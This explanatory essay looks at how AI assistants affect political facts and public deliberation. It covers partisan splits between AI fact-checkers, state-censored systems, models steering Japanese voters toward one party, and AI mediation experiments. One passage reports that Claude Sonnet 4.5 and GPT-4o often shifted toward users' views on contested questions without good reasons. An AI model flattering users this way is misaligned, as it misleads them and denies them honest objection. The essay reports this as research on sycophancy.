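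Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. If this sorting had produced partisan facts, Grok should have been easier on Republicans. On posts that both systems checked, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. In a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 percent of the time, and with each AI system 55 to 58 percent of the time, so much of the disagreement between Grok and Perplexity may come from hard cases and ordinary errors. Still, a Republican and a Democrat who each ask their usual system about the same post would get opposite verdicts about one time in seven.

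In two experiments with 705 people, AI fact-checkers given a political slant changed how much people trusted true and false headlines, even when the slant was opposed to their own politics. The slant didn't affect how well the systems reduced trust in false headlines, but some true headlines gained less trust when both the headline and the system were politically distant from the reader. Incorrect fact-checks also changed people's minds, so two systems that make different mistakes could still leave their users with different beliefs.

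The clearest differences over facts come from governments rather than users. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) gives examples including Russian systems that heavily censor the war in Ukraine and the Chinese system DeepSeek, which avoids sensitive subjects in Chinese politics. Russia has also begun drafting a ban on Western systems such as ChatGPT. Asmolov worries that even democracies could end up with separate national systems that give incompatible accounts of events. Where a state bans foreign systems, citizens lose shared facts because they cannot choose another system, which is a reason to protect people's freedom to leave.

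### The same answer for everyone

AI systems could also make opinion too uniform. Stanford APARC, a research center on the Asia-Pacific, describes an experiment during Japan's general election of February 2026. When researchers asked five models from three companies which party to support, the models overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning positions to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers think the information the models could find online mattered as much as the models' training.

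If all the leading systems draw on the same sources, switching between them may not help a user discover a mistake the systems share. Systems that learned from different audiences would share fewer mistakes, which is an advantage of the divergence that Törnberg and colleagues warn about. Systems that use the same sources but flatter different users would have both drawbacks, because their users would get the same omissions with different slants.

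Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports a survey in which one in five Americans said they ask ChatGPT about politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* argues that AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to change how they understand politics, since most people will keep following little political news. On this view, both fragmentation and uniformity would affect fewer people than the worries about them imply. The argument is weaker for people who come across political news while asking an assistant about something else, such as their taxes or health insurance.

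### Arguing with a machine and with each other

Even if everyone had the same facts, private conversations with AI could replace arguments between citizens. Mutz's surveys suggest that people hear most political disagreement from relatives and colleagues, whom they did not choose for their politics. Someone who asks an assistant about immigration may no longer discuss it with a colleague.

Whether the assistant is a good substitute depends partly on how it handles disagreement. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a system that agrees with every user looks diverse overall, because every opinion appears somewhere in its answers, but none of its users meets an objection. They think a system should point out when other reasonable views exist and change its position only when given a reason. In a small test, Claude Sonnet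 4.5 and GPT-4o often shifted toward users' views on contested questions, and these shifts were rarely based on good reasons.

A machine that does disagree has no feelings to hurt, which may help the people Mutz found avoiding politics to keep the peace. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, talking with an AI system that argued against people's conspiracy beliefs weakened those beliefs by about 20 percent. But arguing with a machine instead of a neighbor gives the neighbor no chance to change their mind. If the 4,000 voters who want a school built around projects put their case only to an assistant, the other 6,000 never hear it.

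AI systems can also mediate between people who disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues tested one such system with small groups in Britain, each considering a political question. Members privately wrote down their opinions, and the system drafted statements that the whole group might accept, then revised the leading draft after members criticized it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and opinions within the groups often moved closer together. The best statements included some of the minority's objections along with the majority's view.

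The experiment shows that AI can help people find a position they share, but not that it can replace a meeting, because the group members never spoke to each other. In an earlier experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2023), opponents on gun control chatted online with each other while an AI system suggested more considerate ways to phrase some of their messages. The conversations went better and people became more willing to let their opponents make their case, but their opinions on guns did not change.

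LSE's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a framework by Chris Anderson and Elena Pro for telling when AI supports citizens' judgment and when it replaces it. In the mediation experiment, people had to state a view before they saw a draft, and they could reject the draft. Someone who asks an assistant how to vote does neither. Both sides must also accept the same AI mediator. That could be hard in a town where conservatives trust one assistant and liberals another, because each side would have reason to suspect the other's choice.
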